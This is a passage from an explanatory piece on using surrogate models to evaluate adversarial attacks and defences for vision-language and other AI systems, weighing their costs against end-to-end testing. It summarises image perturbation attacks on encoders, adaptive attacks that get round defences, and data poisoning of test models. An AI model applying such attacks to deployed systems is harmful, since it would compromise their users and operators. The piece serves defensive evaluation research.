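| Kind of transfer | direct (the same pictures) | direct (the same edited encoder) |
| Distance from the target | unknown, since OpenAI doesn't publish its encoder | same encoder, with the projector and language model unchanged |
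| End-to-end outcome | intended description for 53% of 1,000 pictures at 16/255 | caption score of 17.9 under a strong attack at 8/255, up from 1.6 |
| Adaptive tests | tried against image clean-up, but on older models | attacker had full access to the defended system |
| Date and version | 2026, and an update could change the result | 2026, on an older open model |

The distance between the surrogate and the target is the hardest item to quantify, because similarity scores such as CKA can mislead. It is more useful to know facts such as whether the two models share an ancestor, how much further training the target has had, and how many times larger it is.

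In an adaptive test, the attacker knows about the defence and tries to get around it. Without such a test, a defence may look strong only because the attacks were designed for something else, as when FARE-4 is tested with images computed on plain CLIP.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) adds that a study should name the selection or training process that might make the surrogate and target diverge, and state which conditions it held fixed. This matters when developers optimise against the surrogate, because a score that predicted safety among ordinary encoders may stop doing so for an encoder trained to score well on it.

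Even an end-to-end test may be a surrogate for what happens to people. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) separates assumptions that researchers can check with conversation data from those that need real-world outcomes. Better benchmarks can close only some of the gap between test results and those outcomes. For example, a test of whether ChatGPT recommends the cheap watch doesn't show how many customers would buy it.

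The date matters for the surrogate as well as the target. Schultzberg notes that once a company releases changes based on a surrogate alone, it stops measuring their real effect. The surrogate could then stop being useful without anyone noticing. He proposes fully testing a random sample of these changes anyway.

### The case for working with surrogates

Surrogates save computation and can be studied when a product's weights are secret. They also allow experiments that would ruin a real product. For example, Souly and colleagues poisoned the training data of their test models, which no company would do to its own product.

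Surrogates also let researchers train two small models that differ in only one respect, so they can be fairly sure what caused a difference in the results. König and colleagues therefore regard internal validity as a strength of proxy experiments. A comparison of two commercial products is closer to the system of interest but rarely explains the differences it finds. The fine-tuned copies of Llama 3 showed that soft prompts transfer between closely related models, which helped to explain why they fail to transfer between others.

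Researchers can eventually trust a surrogate enough to use it in place of the real outcome for some purposes. Buyse and colleagues note that AIDS trials had begun to rely on the amount of virus in the blood and immune cell counts instead of waiting for patients to become ill. Encoder tests have no comparable record yet, because few studies measure many defences on both the encoder and the deployed system. Such studies could find only a weak link between surrogate and outcome. Schultzberg found a weak link in 183 experiments from the media site Upworthy, despite precise measurements, and his decision rule sent all 183 changes to a live test.

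Even an imperfect surrogate can save most of the cost of searching for a defence. Suppose a team has 40 candidate defences, an encoder test costs one unit, and a full-system test costs 100. Testing every candidate in the full system would cost 4,000 units. Screening all 40 on the encoder and testing the best five in the full system would cost 540. For another 200, the team could also run full-system tests on two of the rejected defences, chosen at random, and begin to learn how often the encoder test rejects a defence that works.
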